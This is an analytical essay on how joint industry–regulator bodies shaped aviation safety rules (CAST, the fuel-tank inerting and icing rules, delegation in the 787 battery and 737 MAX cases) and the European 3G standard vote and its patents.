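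In 1996 one airliner crashed into the Florida Everglades and another exploded off Long Island. In response, a White House commission set a goal of 80% fewer accidents within ten years, according to AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved*. The airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union had already founded a joint safety group in January 1997, according to *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* by Bozin, who worked for the association. Industry and the FAA then began working together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which aimed to cut the risk of death by 80% in a decade.

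The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures risk in "full planeload equivalents", the share of people on board who die in an accident. A crash that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25, however big the plane is. In CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), 65 accidents add up to 13.9 planeloads, so the average accident killed about a fifth of the people on board. The chart breaks this total down by type of accident, such as losing control in flight or flying a working aircraft into the ground. CAST looks for changes that would have prevented the deadliest types, and its members adopt them voluntarily.

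The team takes its agenda largely from the accident record, so it is hard for members to steer it away from an awkward subject. The drawback is that the record doesn't include hazards that haven't yet killed anyone.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than the goal. But airline crashes are so rare that the choice of years greatly affects this figure. The table uses annual deaths from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*.

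| Years compared | Deaths before | Deaths after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 with 2008 | 1 | 3 | Tripled |
| 1997–1999 with 2006–2008 | 21 | 54 | More than doubled |
| 1994–1996 with 2006–2008 | 787 | 54 | Fell by 93% |

These raw counts don't adjust for growth in traffic, and they differ from CAST's measure. Still, the FAA can't have got 83% by comparing 1998 alone with 2008 alone, and a different baseline could have given a very different figure. Longer periods are more reliable, and they show a real improvement. US investigators counted 71 fatal airline accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group. The yearly average fell by about two-thirds.

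It is less clear how much of the fall in US risk was due to CAST. Flying had been getting safer for decades, and Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled flight has roughly halved every ten years. The Flight Safety Foundation reports one passenger death per 1.3 million boardings worldwide in 1988–1997 and one per 2.7 million in the following decade. If US risk had followed that trend, it would have fallen by 50% between 1998 and 2008. By the FAA's figure, it fell by 83%. The older trend could therefore explain 50 of the 83 percentage points, leaving 33 for everything that was new in that decade, including CAST.

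New equipment must account for some of those 33. As of early 2009, no aircraft with a working terrain-warning system had ever flown into the ground under its pilots' control, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), credits the 83% to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". But CAST may have helped airlines adopt new equipment sooner, and the old trend might have slowed without CAST. It probably deserves a fair amount of credit, but well short of the whole 83%.

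CAST was fast partly because it didn't need to write rules. Airlines still faced some pressure to take its voluntary measures seriously, since FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks CAST identified and can watch it more closely if it hasn't. Members also wanted much the same result, because a crash is bad for airlines, manufacturers and pilots alike. But a voluntary team can easily pass over a measure that its members consider too expensive, so we can't learn much from CAST's success about how joint committees handle expensive measures.

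### Two committees on exploding fuel tanks

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that vapour in its almost empty centre fuel tank had blown up, but never found what ignited it. A fuel tank explosion needs vapour, oxygen and a spark. Regulators had always assumed that the vapour would sometimes be flammable, and had concentrated on preventing sparks. In December 1996 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, urged the FAA to tackle the vapour as well. One method is *inerting*, replacing much of the air in the tank with nitrogen.

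The FAA took the question to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which it had set up in 1991 to get advice on safety rules from industry and the public. It gave a working group six months from January 1998 to produce text for a rule, and warned that it would otherwise start writing one by itself (FAA (1998)). The American and European manufacturers' associations chaired the group, which also included airlines, pilots, oil companies and the regulators.

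The group calculated that centre tanks next to hot equipment contained flammable vapour for about 30% of operating time, compared with 5% for wing tanks, which had a much better safety record. It proposed a limit of 7% for new aircraft designs, and in 2001 the FAA adopted a requirement based on this advice. For planes already in service, the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998) recommended only further study. It estimated that onboard inerting equipment would cost at least $20 billion over ten years, while the FAA expected explosions in that time to cost $2 billion. Lopez reported at the time that the consumer advocate Paul Hudson, who called the report "inadequate", was the only committee member to oppose it.

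In 2000 the FAA asked a second group to study only fuel tank inerting. Managers from Boeing and British Airways chaired the group, and about 70 experts spent more than 50,000 hours on it. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) found no system with benefits close to its cost, so it proposed no rule.

| System | Cost, 1998 report | Cost, 2001 report | Benefit, 2001 report |
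|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment on board, all tanks | $37.3 billion | $20.8 billion | $0.44 billion |
| Equipment on board, centre tank only | $32.6 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.26 billion |
| Nitrogen supplied at airports, centre tank only | $3–4 billion | $10.4 billion | $0.25 billion |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers ten years and the others cover 2005 to 2020, discounted to 2005 values. Even so, in three years the estimate for on-board protection of the centre tank fell by 70% and the estimate for airport nitrogen roughly tripled, so the estimates were too unstable to be a good basis for ruling out any option.

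When the chairmen presented the report to the parent committee in August 2001, they said that costs would "far exceed the benefits". Members asked for the names and qualifications of the people behind the cost analysis and agreed that many questions about it remained unanswered, according to the minutes in FAA's *Executive Committee of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Meeting* (2001). The committee gave members a month to send in objections and allowed for minority views.

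### The regulator builds its own system

Meanwhile, FAA engineers were working on inerting at the agency's technical centre in New Jersey. They used bundles of hollow fibres, already common in medicine, that separate nitrogen from oxygen when compressed air passes through them. Because a jet engine supplies compressed air, the plane doesn't have to carry tanks of nitrogen. Cavage and Morrison describe the resulting system in *Development and Testing of the FAA Simplified Fuel Tank Inerting System*.

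The engineers also checked how much oxygen a tank can safely contain. Air is about 21% oxygen. Military designers aimed for no more than 9% because their tanks had to survive enemy fire, which is a much stronger ignition source than sparks from faulty wiring. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2005) explains that 12% was low enough to prevent an explosion at sea level, so the equipment could be smaller and simpler. By the end of 2002 the agency had shown reporters a 160-pound unit, described in AVweb's *Affordable Explosion Prevention*, and Boeing had applied for approval to put an inerting system in its 747s. FAA prototypes later flew on Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

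FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2005), a proposed rule, called the technology "vastly cheaper than originally thought". The final rule, FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), covers about 2,700 existing Airbus and Boeing planes and 2,300 new ones. It limits how often a tank may be flammable and lets companies choose the method. Airlines had until 2016 to protect their existing planes or stop carrying passengers in them.

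The FAA expected the rule to prevent one or two accidents in 35 years. It valued the loss of a full 747 or Airbus A380 at $1.2 billion or more, so two such accidents would cost at least $2.4 billion, though most airliners are smaller. The 2001 estimates covered the world's fleet and the rule only America's, but a system costing nearly $10 billion would have been very hard to justify with benefits on this scale. The FAA's case therefore depended on the price having come down, and airlines weren't convinced it had come down enough. Three months before the rule appeared, they told the White House in the Air Transport Association's *Briefing for Susan E. Dudley* (2008) that they could not support it as written.

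### Biased, or stuck with heavy designs?

The working groups' estimates might have been high partly because their members would have to pay and partly because the cheaper design didn't exist yet.

The FAA itself was partly responsible for the heavier designs. It instructed the 2001 group to count a tank as inert only below 10% oxygen, unless the group had data showing otherwise. The effect of that choice is easy to estimate. If pure nitrogen flows in and mixes evenly with the air, the amount needed to bring the oxygen down to *x*% is

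ln(21/*x*)

times the volume of the empty space in the tank. This gives 0.85 for the military's 9%, 0.74 for the group's 10% and 0.56 for the FAA's later 12%. The last figure is about a quarter less than the group had to plan for. The saving is somewhat greater in practice, because the fibres don't produce pure nitrogen. That helps, but a quarter less gas wouldn't make a $10 billion system affordable, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, such as a simpler design.

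The group had looked at a scaled-down system for the centre tank, listed in the table at $9.9 billion. Its members thought the equipment would break down often and be hard to fit into existing planes. They were describing the technology of 2001, and they recommended research on better membranes.

One of the group's assumptions did favour the companies. Most members accepted that a separate programme to remove sources of sparks would prevent 75% of future explosions, leaving only 25% for inerting to prevent. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, later called this too optimistic and considered 50% reasonable. Using 50% doubles the benefit of the scaled-down inerting system to about $0.5 billion. Even if the spark programme prevented no explosions, the benefit would be only about $1 billion. The assumption made inerting look worse, but the cost estimates decided the result,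 and the people who knew most about those costs worked for the companies that would bear them.

This falls well short of proving capture, because the group published its assumptions and its members included the FAA and an organisation for the families of crash victims. More likely, few of the members had much reason to look hard for a cheap answer. The FAA's engineers did have a reason, and they had a laboratory where they could look for one. In the delivery-robot example, the city halved its expected loss by running its own test, and the FAA's test of the oxygen limit played a similar role here. Airbus and Boeing both helped with the later research, so it was joint work too, but this time the FAA was building something instead of asking whether others thought it practical.

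The two groups' work also accounts for only part of the delay, since it took up a total of about 18 months of the 12 years between the crash and the rule. Even after unveiling a working prototype, the FAA took three years to propose a rule and nearly three more to finish it. The groups' reports may have slowed the rule down by giving opponents a strong argument.

Some of that time was spent arguing over how often fuel tanks explode. The FAA had assumed one accident per 60 million flight hours. Airbus and most of the airlines that commented wanted one per 140 million, which would have made the rule look less worthwhile. Boeing pointed out that the recent record was better partly because of the campaign against sparks, and suggested one per 100 million, which the FAA accepted. Boeing had less to lose from a rule than Airbus because it already planned to install inerting in all its new planes.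 Their disagreement helped the FAA see what was wrong with the 140 million figure.

The FAA had also learned not to take manufacturers' calculations on trust. One company had submitted an analysis claiming that its planes would develop a source of ignition less than once in a billion flight hours. When the same models went through the stricter review ordered in 2001, it turned up about 80 new unsafe conditions. (Boeing's 787 batteries and 737 MAX later raised similar doubts about leaving such analyses to the manufacturer.)

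### Twenty years for an icing rule

In October 1994 a commuter airliner crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, after flying through freezing drizzle. Manufacturers had tested planes in clouds of tiny droplets, which freeze at the front edge of the wing, where the de-icing equipment is. Drizzle and rain contain much larger drops that can run further back before they freeze. At Roselawn a ridge of ice formed behind the de-icing equipment and disturbed the airflow, which moved a control surface and rolled the plane over.

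The FAA again turned to its advisory committee and gave it a quick task and a slow one. The quick task was to decide whether planes needed a device to warn pilots of ice. According to its task record, the FAA scheduled a final rule for March 2000, but only if members reached a consensus that the devices were necessary. The slow task was to define the weather that contains large drops, and then work out how a manufacturer could show that a plane was safe in it, either for long enough to escape or indefinitely.

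The FAA published its proposal on supercooled large drops on 29 June 2010. The final rule, *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014), followed on 4 November 2014. AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Icing Certification Rule* noted that this was 20 years after the crash that prompted it.

Some of the delay came from gaps in the science. Engineers can't design a useful test for large drops unless they know how big the drops get, how much water they contain and how far the bad weather extends. To find out, researchers had to fly instruments through dangerous and fairly uncommon clouds. The FAA recognised this from the start and listed the subject as a long-term project.

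By June 2010 the agency had defined the conditions well enough to publish a complete proposal, so the last four years and four months went to comments, revisions and official approval rather than measuring clouds. The dates don't show how much of the previous 16 years went to measuring clouds and how much to arguing about them. In a committee that works by consensus, arguments can also lead to more measurement, because a member who dislikes a requirement can always ask for more data.

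Not all its members stood to gain from finishing, either. According to ISHN's *FAA revises icing standards for new transport airplanes*, the large-drop requirements apply to planes that weigh less than 60,000 pounds at takeoff or have a direct mechanical link between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. Mechanical controls are singled out for a good reason, since ice can move them against the pilot's will, as it did at Roselawn. Passengers on smaller planes had the most to gain from an earlier rule. But the rule affects only designs whose certification begins after it takes effect, so any manufacturer that applied sooner avoided the cost, much as developers can avoid the EU's AI requirements by releasing a system before the new deadline.

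The FAA could build a fuel tank, fill it with vapour and try to ignite it, so one laboratory could settle the oxygen limit in a few years. It couldn't create freezing drizzle on demand, so that evidence took longer to collect. When evidence will take that long, a regulator does better to pay for the measurements before it convenes a committee, and to adopt the parts of the rule that don't depend on them while it waits.

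## What happened when aircraft makers helped set and check their own requirements?

Aircraft makers advised the FAA on its fuel tank and icing rules, and they also do much of the checking that their own planes meet such rules. This is called *delegation*: a company's own staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. US law lets the FAA delegate testing and inspection to qualified private people. For many years it appointed individual engineers. In 2005 it began authorising organisations, and Boeing received this status in August 2009. The engineers who do this work stay on Boeing's payroll, but they act for the FAA when they approve a test report or a safety analysis.

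The FAA sets the requirements, approves the aircraft maker's plan for showing it meets them, and decides which checks to delegate. Only the FAA can issue a type certificate, its approval of a new design, as the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) explains.

### Judging the engineers instead of the machine

The FAA relies on company engineers partly because it has few of its own. The office that oversees Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and had to do the FAA's share of the checks as well as supervise the checks Boeing did.

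Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, argues that the problem is more basic than staffing. A regulator of complex technology inevitably reaches a point where it can't assess the machine itself, because some of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. The regulator therefore hands technical questions to people who have this knowledge and judges whether it can trust them.

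If Downer is right, hiring more inspectors would help only up to a point. The regulator would also need to know whether the engineers it trusts understand the technology well enough and feel free to speak up. The engineers didn't understand the batteries on Boeing's 787 well enough, and much of what Boeing knew about the 737 MAX never reached the FAA in a usable form.

### A battery the rules didn't cover

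In 2004 Boeing told the FAA it wanted to put two large lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The FAA's rules dealt with older types of battery. Lithium-ion cells are more prone to *thermal runaway*, in which a hot cell sets off reactions that make it hotter, until it releases smoke or catches fire. The agency therefore published nine special conditions for the aircraft in October 2007. Applicants take a full part in developing such conditions, and the FAA also consulted members of a joint committee that included Boeing and its battery suppliers.

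The conditions were still strict. The second required Boeing to rule out thermal runaway, and the sixth required protection against the heat from a short circuit in a single cell. The main US pilots' union wanted firmer wording on fire and toxic gases, but the FAA issued the conditions as proposed. A battery that met the second condition as written could not have failed the way the 787's did.

The weakness was in the methods used to show that the battery met the requirements. In November 2006 GS Yuasa, the battery's Japanese maker, drove a steel nail into one of the eight cells of a prototype to cause a short circuit inside it. The cell released smoke and its neighbours got warmer, but none of them vented. Boeing concluded that a short circuit would affect only one cell. The plan that the FAA approved in January 2007 didn't include a short-circuit test, and officials and Boeing staff later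 testified that they had believed only overcharging could cause a runaway.

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston, after the passengers had left. A short circuit in one cell had spread to the other seven. Nine days later a battery failure forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan, and regulators grounded all 787s worldwide. American and Japanese investigators then ran nail tests of their own.

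| Who ran the test | Battery temperature | Electrically grounded, as on the aircraft? | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | As on a typical flight | No | No |
| US investigators | 11–14°C | Yes | No, but the cell welded itself to the battery case |
| US investigators | 70°C, the permitted maximum | No | Yes, to every cell |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
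| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes |

The runaway spread in three of the five later tests. It did not spread in the only one that, like GS Yuasa's, used an ungrounded battery below its maximum temperature. Nothing suggests that GS Yuasa chose easy conditions on purpose, and its test temperature was realistic. But the companies had no record of repeating the test, and one success on a prototype was very little evidence for a claim on which the aircraft's safety depended.

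### Two failures in 52,000 hours

Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed, so the expected number of failures was 52,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.0052. If failures occur independently, the chance of two or more is

1 − (1 + 0.0052)*e*^(−0.0052),

or about 1 in 74,000. If the prediction applied separately to each of the aircraft's two batteries, the chance rises to about 1 in 19,000, which is still tiny. The prediction was almost certainly wrong. Two failures are too few to fix the true rate, but even the low end of a 95% confidence interval is about one in 215,000 hours, more than 45 times the predicted rate.

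GS Yuasa had based its figure on about 14,000 of its industrial cells, none of which had failed. That sample could have been large enough. To show with 95% confidence that an eight-cell battery vents less than once in 10 million hours, a company needs about 30 million hours of battery operation without venting, or 240 million cell hours. If all 14,000 cells ran continuously, they would reach that total in about two years.

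The NTSB accepted GS Yuasa's method of estimating the failure rate from industrial cells as normal industry practice, but found no documented analysis of how conditions on an aircraft, such as changes in altitude, might affect the cells. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) notes that researchers who study technology have doubts about relying on reliability assessments. The battery illustrates one reason for caution, which is that a sound failure rate for one use can be badly wrong for another.

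### A stricter standard, five months too late

The FAA had set up the joint battery committee in 2006 under RTCA, a private body whose advice the agency often follows. Boeing co-chaired the committee, and the members included the FAA, the US armed forces, airlines, GS Yuasa and Thales, which designed the 787's battery system. The committee's standard, DO-311, appeared in March 2008, five months after the special conditions.

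DO-311, written by a committee that Boeing helped to lead, was stricter than the FAA's own special conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of regulatory capture. The special conditions allowed failures that led to a dangerous build-up of gas if they were no more likely than once in 10 million flight hours, while DO-311 set the limit at once in a billion, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Puts 787 Battery Through Safety Tests It Once Avoided* (2013). But Boeing did not have to meet DO-311 on the aircraft it was building. The FAA adopted the standard in April 2011, four months before it certified the 787, but never applied it to the plane's original battery.

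Boeing explained that it had already completed its certification plans and begun testing when the standard, DO-311, came out. One of its engineers added that some of the roughly 104 requirements went beyond the special conditions. The timing was a fair reason not to start again in 2008. But in March 2013, with its planes grounded, Boeing was testing a redesigned battery to DO-311 and expected to finish within two weeks, so the tests evidently did not take long to run. Building a battery that could pass them was harder, and a former supplier to the 787 programme spent $6 million and several years trying to do so.

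DO-311 might not have prevented the fires. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) noted that the standard didn't fully cover how a battery is installed in an aircraft, and the FAA later worked on adding a test that forces a single cell into thermal runaway. But DO-311 did include a containment test, which one manufacturer said it had passed only by using a less volatile battery chemistry. The test might therefore have led Boeing to use safer cells or a stronger box. The redesigned 787 battery has a sealed steel enclosure that vents smoke outside the aircraft.

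### The people who already knew

By 2000, years before the 787's nail test, researchers working on hybrid cars had shown that a short circuit inside one lithium-ion cell could cause thermal runaway, which might spread to other cells. They belonged to a research partnership of seven US federal agencies, 19 federal laboratories and three carmakers. But the partnership was in the car industry, and the FAA relied mainly on Boeing to say which tests the 787's battery needed.

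This slightly weakens Downer's argument. The FAA may well have been unable to judge the battery without help, but the manufacturer wasn't the only possible source of it. The NTSB advised the FAA to set up panels of independent experts when it certifies new technology, and to do so as early as possible, because manufacturers have to settle their designs years before the aircraft enters service. In August 2014 the FAA replied that it was arranging internal meetings on how to do this.

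Boeing's authorised engineers and the FAA's own staff both reviewed the safety assessment, and neither noticed that it ignored the worst effects of a short circuit, so delegation alone doesn't explain the mistake. No document linked each special condition to the hazards, assumptions and tests behind it. Such a document would probably have shown that nobody had tested for the runaway that the second condition prohibited.

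In March 2014 a joint FAA–Boeing team reported that the 787 "was soundly designed". Eight months later the NTSB concluded that the Boston fire happened because Boeing had not designed against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA had not noticed. The two reviews had different scopes, but the more critical one came from an agency that had no part in approving the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX and a function that changed

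MCAS was software that could push the nose of the 737 MAX down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Boeing first designed it for certain tight turns at high speed. It later modified the software to also work at low speeds, which made a relatively mild system much more aggressive. A false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

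Every 737 MAX had two of these sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. This broke an FAA requirement and a long-standing engineering principle, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020).

After the second crash, the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification with some of its own staff. Their chairman, Christopher Hart, had signed the NTSB's advice on outside experts five years earlier. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety documents as MCAS changed. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but it received the information in fragments, which went to separate groups. The reviewers believed that if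 the FAA's specialists had seen all of it, they would probably have demanded further analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

The rules for updated aircraft made the sensors easier to overlook. Inspectors concentrate on the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect. MCAS depended on the sensors but didn't affect them, and they were the same as on the previous 737. The reviewers recommended that inspectors also examine any part that could affect a changed part.

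Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, one to notice and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move it just over one degree in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice as much movement. The FAA (2021) listed the software's ability to repeat its command as a safety issue, second only to its use of a single sensor.

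The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, and the reviewers found no studies to support it. Real pilots may be startled, or have to deal with several alarms at once. Nobody had designed a test of how people would cope with MCAS. Removing MCAS from the draft flight crew manual also left the FAA board that assesses training without a full understanding of the system.

### What the FAA wasn't told

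After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of a congressional committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The staff found several cases in which Boeing engineers who were supposed to act for the FAA failed to pass on safety information. Business Jet Traveler reported that one of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but didn't tell the FAA. Boeing also withheld information relevant to how pilots would respond to an MCAS fault. The committee called withholding it inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to share the information.

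The international reviewers had heard of signs of "undue pressures" on these engineers too. That is a serious problem if Downer is right that the FAA has to judge people instead of machines. An engineer may be honest and skilled, but the FAA can't rely on her if speaking to it could damage her career.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

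Congress passed a reform law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, in 2020. In February 2021 the leaders of the House Transportation Committee (2021) were still pressing the FAA to implement it without delay. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that, even after the crashes, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests concerned one of the assumptions that had already failed, and the FAA ran them while deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again.

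### The case for keeping delegation

Aviation became extremely safe while regulators relied on company engineers. In the five years before the 2019 Joint Authorities Technical Review, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Most aviation authorities delegate work to company engineers, and the review concluded that extensive delegation doesn't make flying less safe as long as the regulator stays involved. It asked the FAA to employ enough experienced specialists and to make sure Boeing's authorised engineers could contact them without fear of punishment. The NTSB also called reliance on manufacturers' expertise a necessary part of certification.

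The safety record is good evidence that delegation can work, but training, maintenance and voluntary safety programmes also contributed to it. Much of the record comes from familiar technology, so it is weaker evidence of how well delegation works for a new kind of battery or a new use of an old control surface. The FAA went too far when it claimed, after two crashes of a design it had approved, that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs" (quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*).

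If the FAA ended delegation, it would need many more engineers with recent experience of building aircraft, and it would probably have to hire a lot of them from the manufacturers. Those who came from Boeing would no longer depend on the company for their pay, but they might still share its assumptions.

### Mistakes in writing and mistakes in checking

If the House committee is right, the FAA failed to apply an adequate requirement that already existed, so the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor was mainly a failure of enforcement. The engineers who kept their concerns inside Boeing are another example of how checking can fail, but their case is weak evidence about who should write the rules.

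The FAA had written the untested four-second assumption into its own guidance, and it was also slow to adopt better guidance. In 2002 a joint advisory committee sent it a revised text on analysing system failures, which called for extra caution wherever a safety case depended on weak data or assumptions. The FAA still hadn't issued the text in 2014, and in 2019 the international reviewers complained that companies could still use "geriatric guidance". Boeing said that it had followed the 2002 draft for the 787, but the NTSB found that Boeing's battery analysis didn't appear to follow it.

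The 787 case falls between writing a requirement and checking that it was met. The FAA wrote a demanding requirement but let Boeing propose the evidence that would satisfy it, which gave Boeing a large say in how strict the requirement was in practice. Outside experts would have been most useful when Boeing was proposing that evidence. The Japanese investigators needed only a grounded battery at 30°C to make the runaway spread, and someone with no stake in the aircraft could have asked for that test in 2006, more than six years before the fire in Boston.

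## Did joint research and standards serve telecom users or the companies that wrote them?

A telecom standard mainly has to make one company's phone work on another company's network, whereas aviation standards exist mainly to prevent failures. Users can tell whether their phones connect, but they can't easily see how much the patents in the standard add to the price of a phone, or how well the standard protects their data.

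Common standards brought large gains. In the early 1990s Western Europe had several incompatible analogue phone systems, which kept phones expensive and made it impossible to use one everywhere. *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication* (Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, 2013) reports that only 7.4 million of the region's more than 300 million people were using these systems at the end of 1993. GSM, the common digital standard, replaced them. According to *Friedhelm Hillebrand*, ETSI's interview with the former chairman of its mobile committee, the number of countries with GSM networks doubled from 70 to 140 between 1996 and 2000. Cheaper electronics and competition between operators helped too, but nobody could have used the same phone across Europe without a shared standard.

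### What the FRAMES project settled

By the mid-1990s, GSM was clearly going to be too slow for the mobile internet. The EU had been funding research on a successor since the late 1980s, with mixed results. In Ericsson's *EEC-funded research programs*, Thomas Beijer of the Swedish operator Telia recalls that the early researchers worked too much in isolation from industry, so their ideas were too revolutionary.

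Manufacturers had a much bigger part in FRAMES, a project in the EU's communications research programme of 1994–1998. The EU and the project partners shared the costs. Siemens coordinated the 13 other partners, which included Ericsson, Nokia, France Télécom's research laboratory and seven universities, but no regulator. According to CORDIS, the partners designed the project "to create an industrial consensus" in time for ETSI's decision.

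The partners compared more than 12 ways for phones to share the airwaves. GSM phones take turns on a channel. With code division (CDMA), phones transmit at the same time, each using a different code so that the receiver can separate them. The partners merged two early schemes into one proposal with two modes. One mode used turns, with codes as an option, and the other used codes on a wider channel. They also made the modes more alike, for example by making the wide channel exactly three times the width of the narrow one. These similarities should make it cheaper to build a phone that handles both.

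ETSI opened its selection process with a workshop in December 1996. By June 1997 its mobile committee had sorted the proposals into five groups, three of which included FRAMES designs, according to ETSI's *Concept groups for the definition of the UMTS Terrestrial Radio Access (UTRA)* (1998). Two of those groups became the only serious contenders: W-CDMA, which separated users by code on a wide channel, and TD-CDMA, which separated them by both code and time slot.

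The joint research narrowed the options and brought the designs closer together, but it didn't settle which one to use. Ericsson and Nokia backed W-CDMA, and Siemens backed TD-CDMA, although all three had put their names to both designs earlier in 1997.

CORDIS calls FRAMES "instrumental" in reaching agreement, but that appears to be the project's own assessment. *Understanding the long term impact of the Framework Programme* warns that evaluations of EU research rely mostly on participants, who can't yet know the longer-term effects. There is also good reason to doubt the claim, because Europe would probably have had a workable W-CDMA candidate without FRAMES. Fujitsu, NEC and Panasonic had submitted their own wideband CDMA designs, and Hillebrand and colleagues write that the core of W-CDMA came from ARIB, a Japanese standards body. The project's more distinctive contribution may have been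 that engineers in both camps already understood each other's designs.

### The vote in Paris

In December 1997 ETSI's radio specialists reported that all the designs met the requirements, so technical merit alone couldn't decide the matter. In an informal vote that month, W-CDMA received 58.5%, short of the 71% it needed. The committee voted formally in Paris on 28 January 1998. W-CDMA received 61.1% and TD-CDMA 38.7%, according to ETSI's *Executive Summary SMG#24bis* (1998).

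Larger organisations had more votes. Ericsson's *Drama at ETSI* gives W-CDMA 931 of the 1,523 votes cast, 151 short of the number it needed. Most network operators supported W-CDMA, while most manufacturers, including Siemens, Alcatel, Motorola and Sony, supported TD-CDMA. Beijer says that the leading operators had agreed to support W-CDMA a week earlier, more because they wanted peace and a standard that Japan would share than for technical reasons. Users stood to gain from a shared standard too, since a bigger market makes phones cheaper and people can use them in more countries.

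The attendance list includes ministries and telecom regulators, but no recognisable consumer organisation. The operators came closest to representing users, because they would buy the equipment. They shared their customers' interest in cheap, reliable phones, but not in cheap calls.

That evening the two camps made a deal, which the committee adopted the next day. W-CDMA got the *paired* spectrum, where phones send on one frequency and receive on another. TD-CDMA got the smaller *unpaired* part, where sending and receiving take turns on the same frequency. Hillebrand and colleagues recall that nobody abstained, but the minutes record an Austrian operator saying it would abstain because of unsettled patent claims and the possible cost of having two technologies.

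The operator's worry about cost was reasonable. According to Ericsson's *Capitulation*, no European country had put TD-CDMA into use by the time the company wrote its history. Ericsson was on the winning side and its title is not neutral, but T-Mobil had warned at the meeting that operators might be tempted to buy equipment only for the paired band. Engineers nevertheless did "substantial work" after the vote to align the two modes, according to ETSI's *Status report of UMTS activities within SMG2* (1999). The EU had also helped pay for a FRAMES demonstrator that used TD-CDMA, and much of this effort went into a design whose main use in Europe was to make agreement possible.

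Still, the committee had planned to choose in December 1997 and was only about six weeks late. Research on the fourth generation went more smoothly. Werner Mohr, who had spoken for Siemens in Paris, told CORDIS that companies in a later consortium of 29 partners had developed the concepts together, so "there was much more support for the eventual solutions". Mohr was describing work he had taken part in, but his explanation is plausible, since Alcatel, Motorola and NEC all had a strong interest in the outcome in Paris and hadn't been partners in FRAMES.

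### Patents that nobody can avoid

A *standard-essential patent* covers technology that a product must use to follow a standard. Suppose two methods of compressing speech work equally well, and a company has patented one of them. Before a committee chooses, manufacturers can use the free method, so the patent is worth little. If the committee picks the patented method, a manufacturer that won't pay for it can't sell a working phone. ETSI therefore asks owners to license such patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but it doesn't set a price.

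The people who developed GSM tried to prevent any single patent owner from blocking the standard. In *Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure*, Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2002) found that the standard still contained many essential patents, and that patents and alliances helped a few large manufacturers dominate the market. Motorola had an especially strong position and preferred to exchange licences with companies that had valuable patents of their own. This made it hard for newcomers without such patents to enter the market.

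This is good evidence that the standard brought private benefits, but it doesn't show that users were worse off overall. They may have paid more for GSM phones than they would have with more competitors. Without a common standard, though, they might have had to choose among several national systems, each with few suppliers.

ETSI wrote a patent policy in response to the trouble over GSM and used it for the third generation, according to *The limits to IPR standardization policies as evidenced by strategic patenting*. ETSI asked members to declare patents they knew might be essential, but it didn't require them to search for any and didn't search itself. By the time of the Paris meeting, Siemens had identified 60 companies with relevant patents, but only about 20 of them had replied to ETSI, so the members were choosing a technology without knowing who would be able to charge for it.

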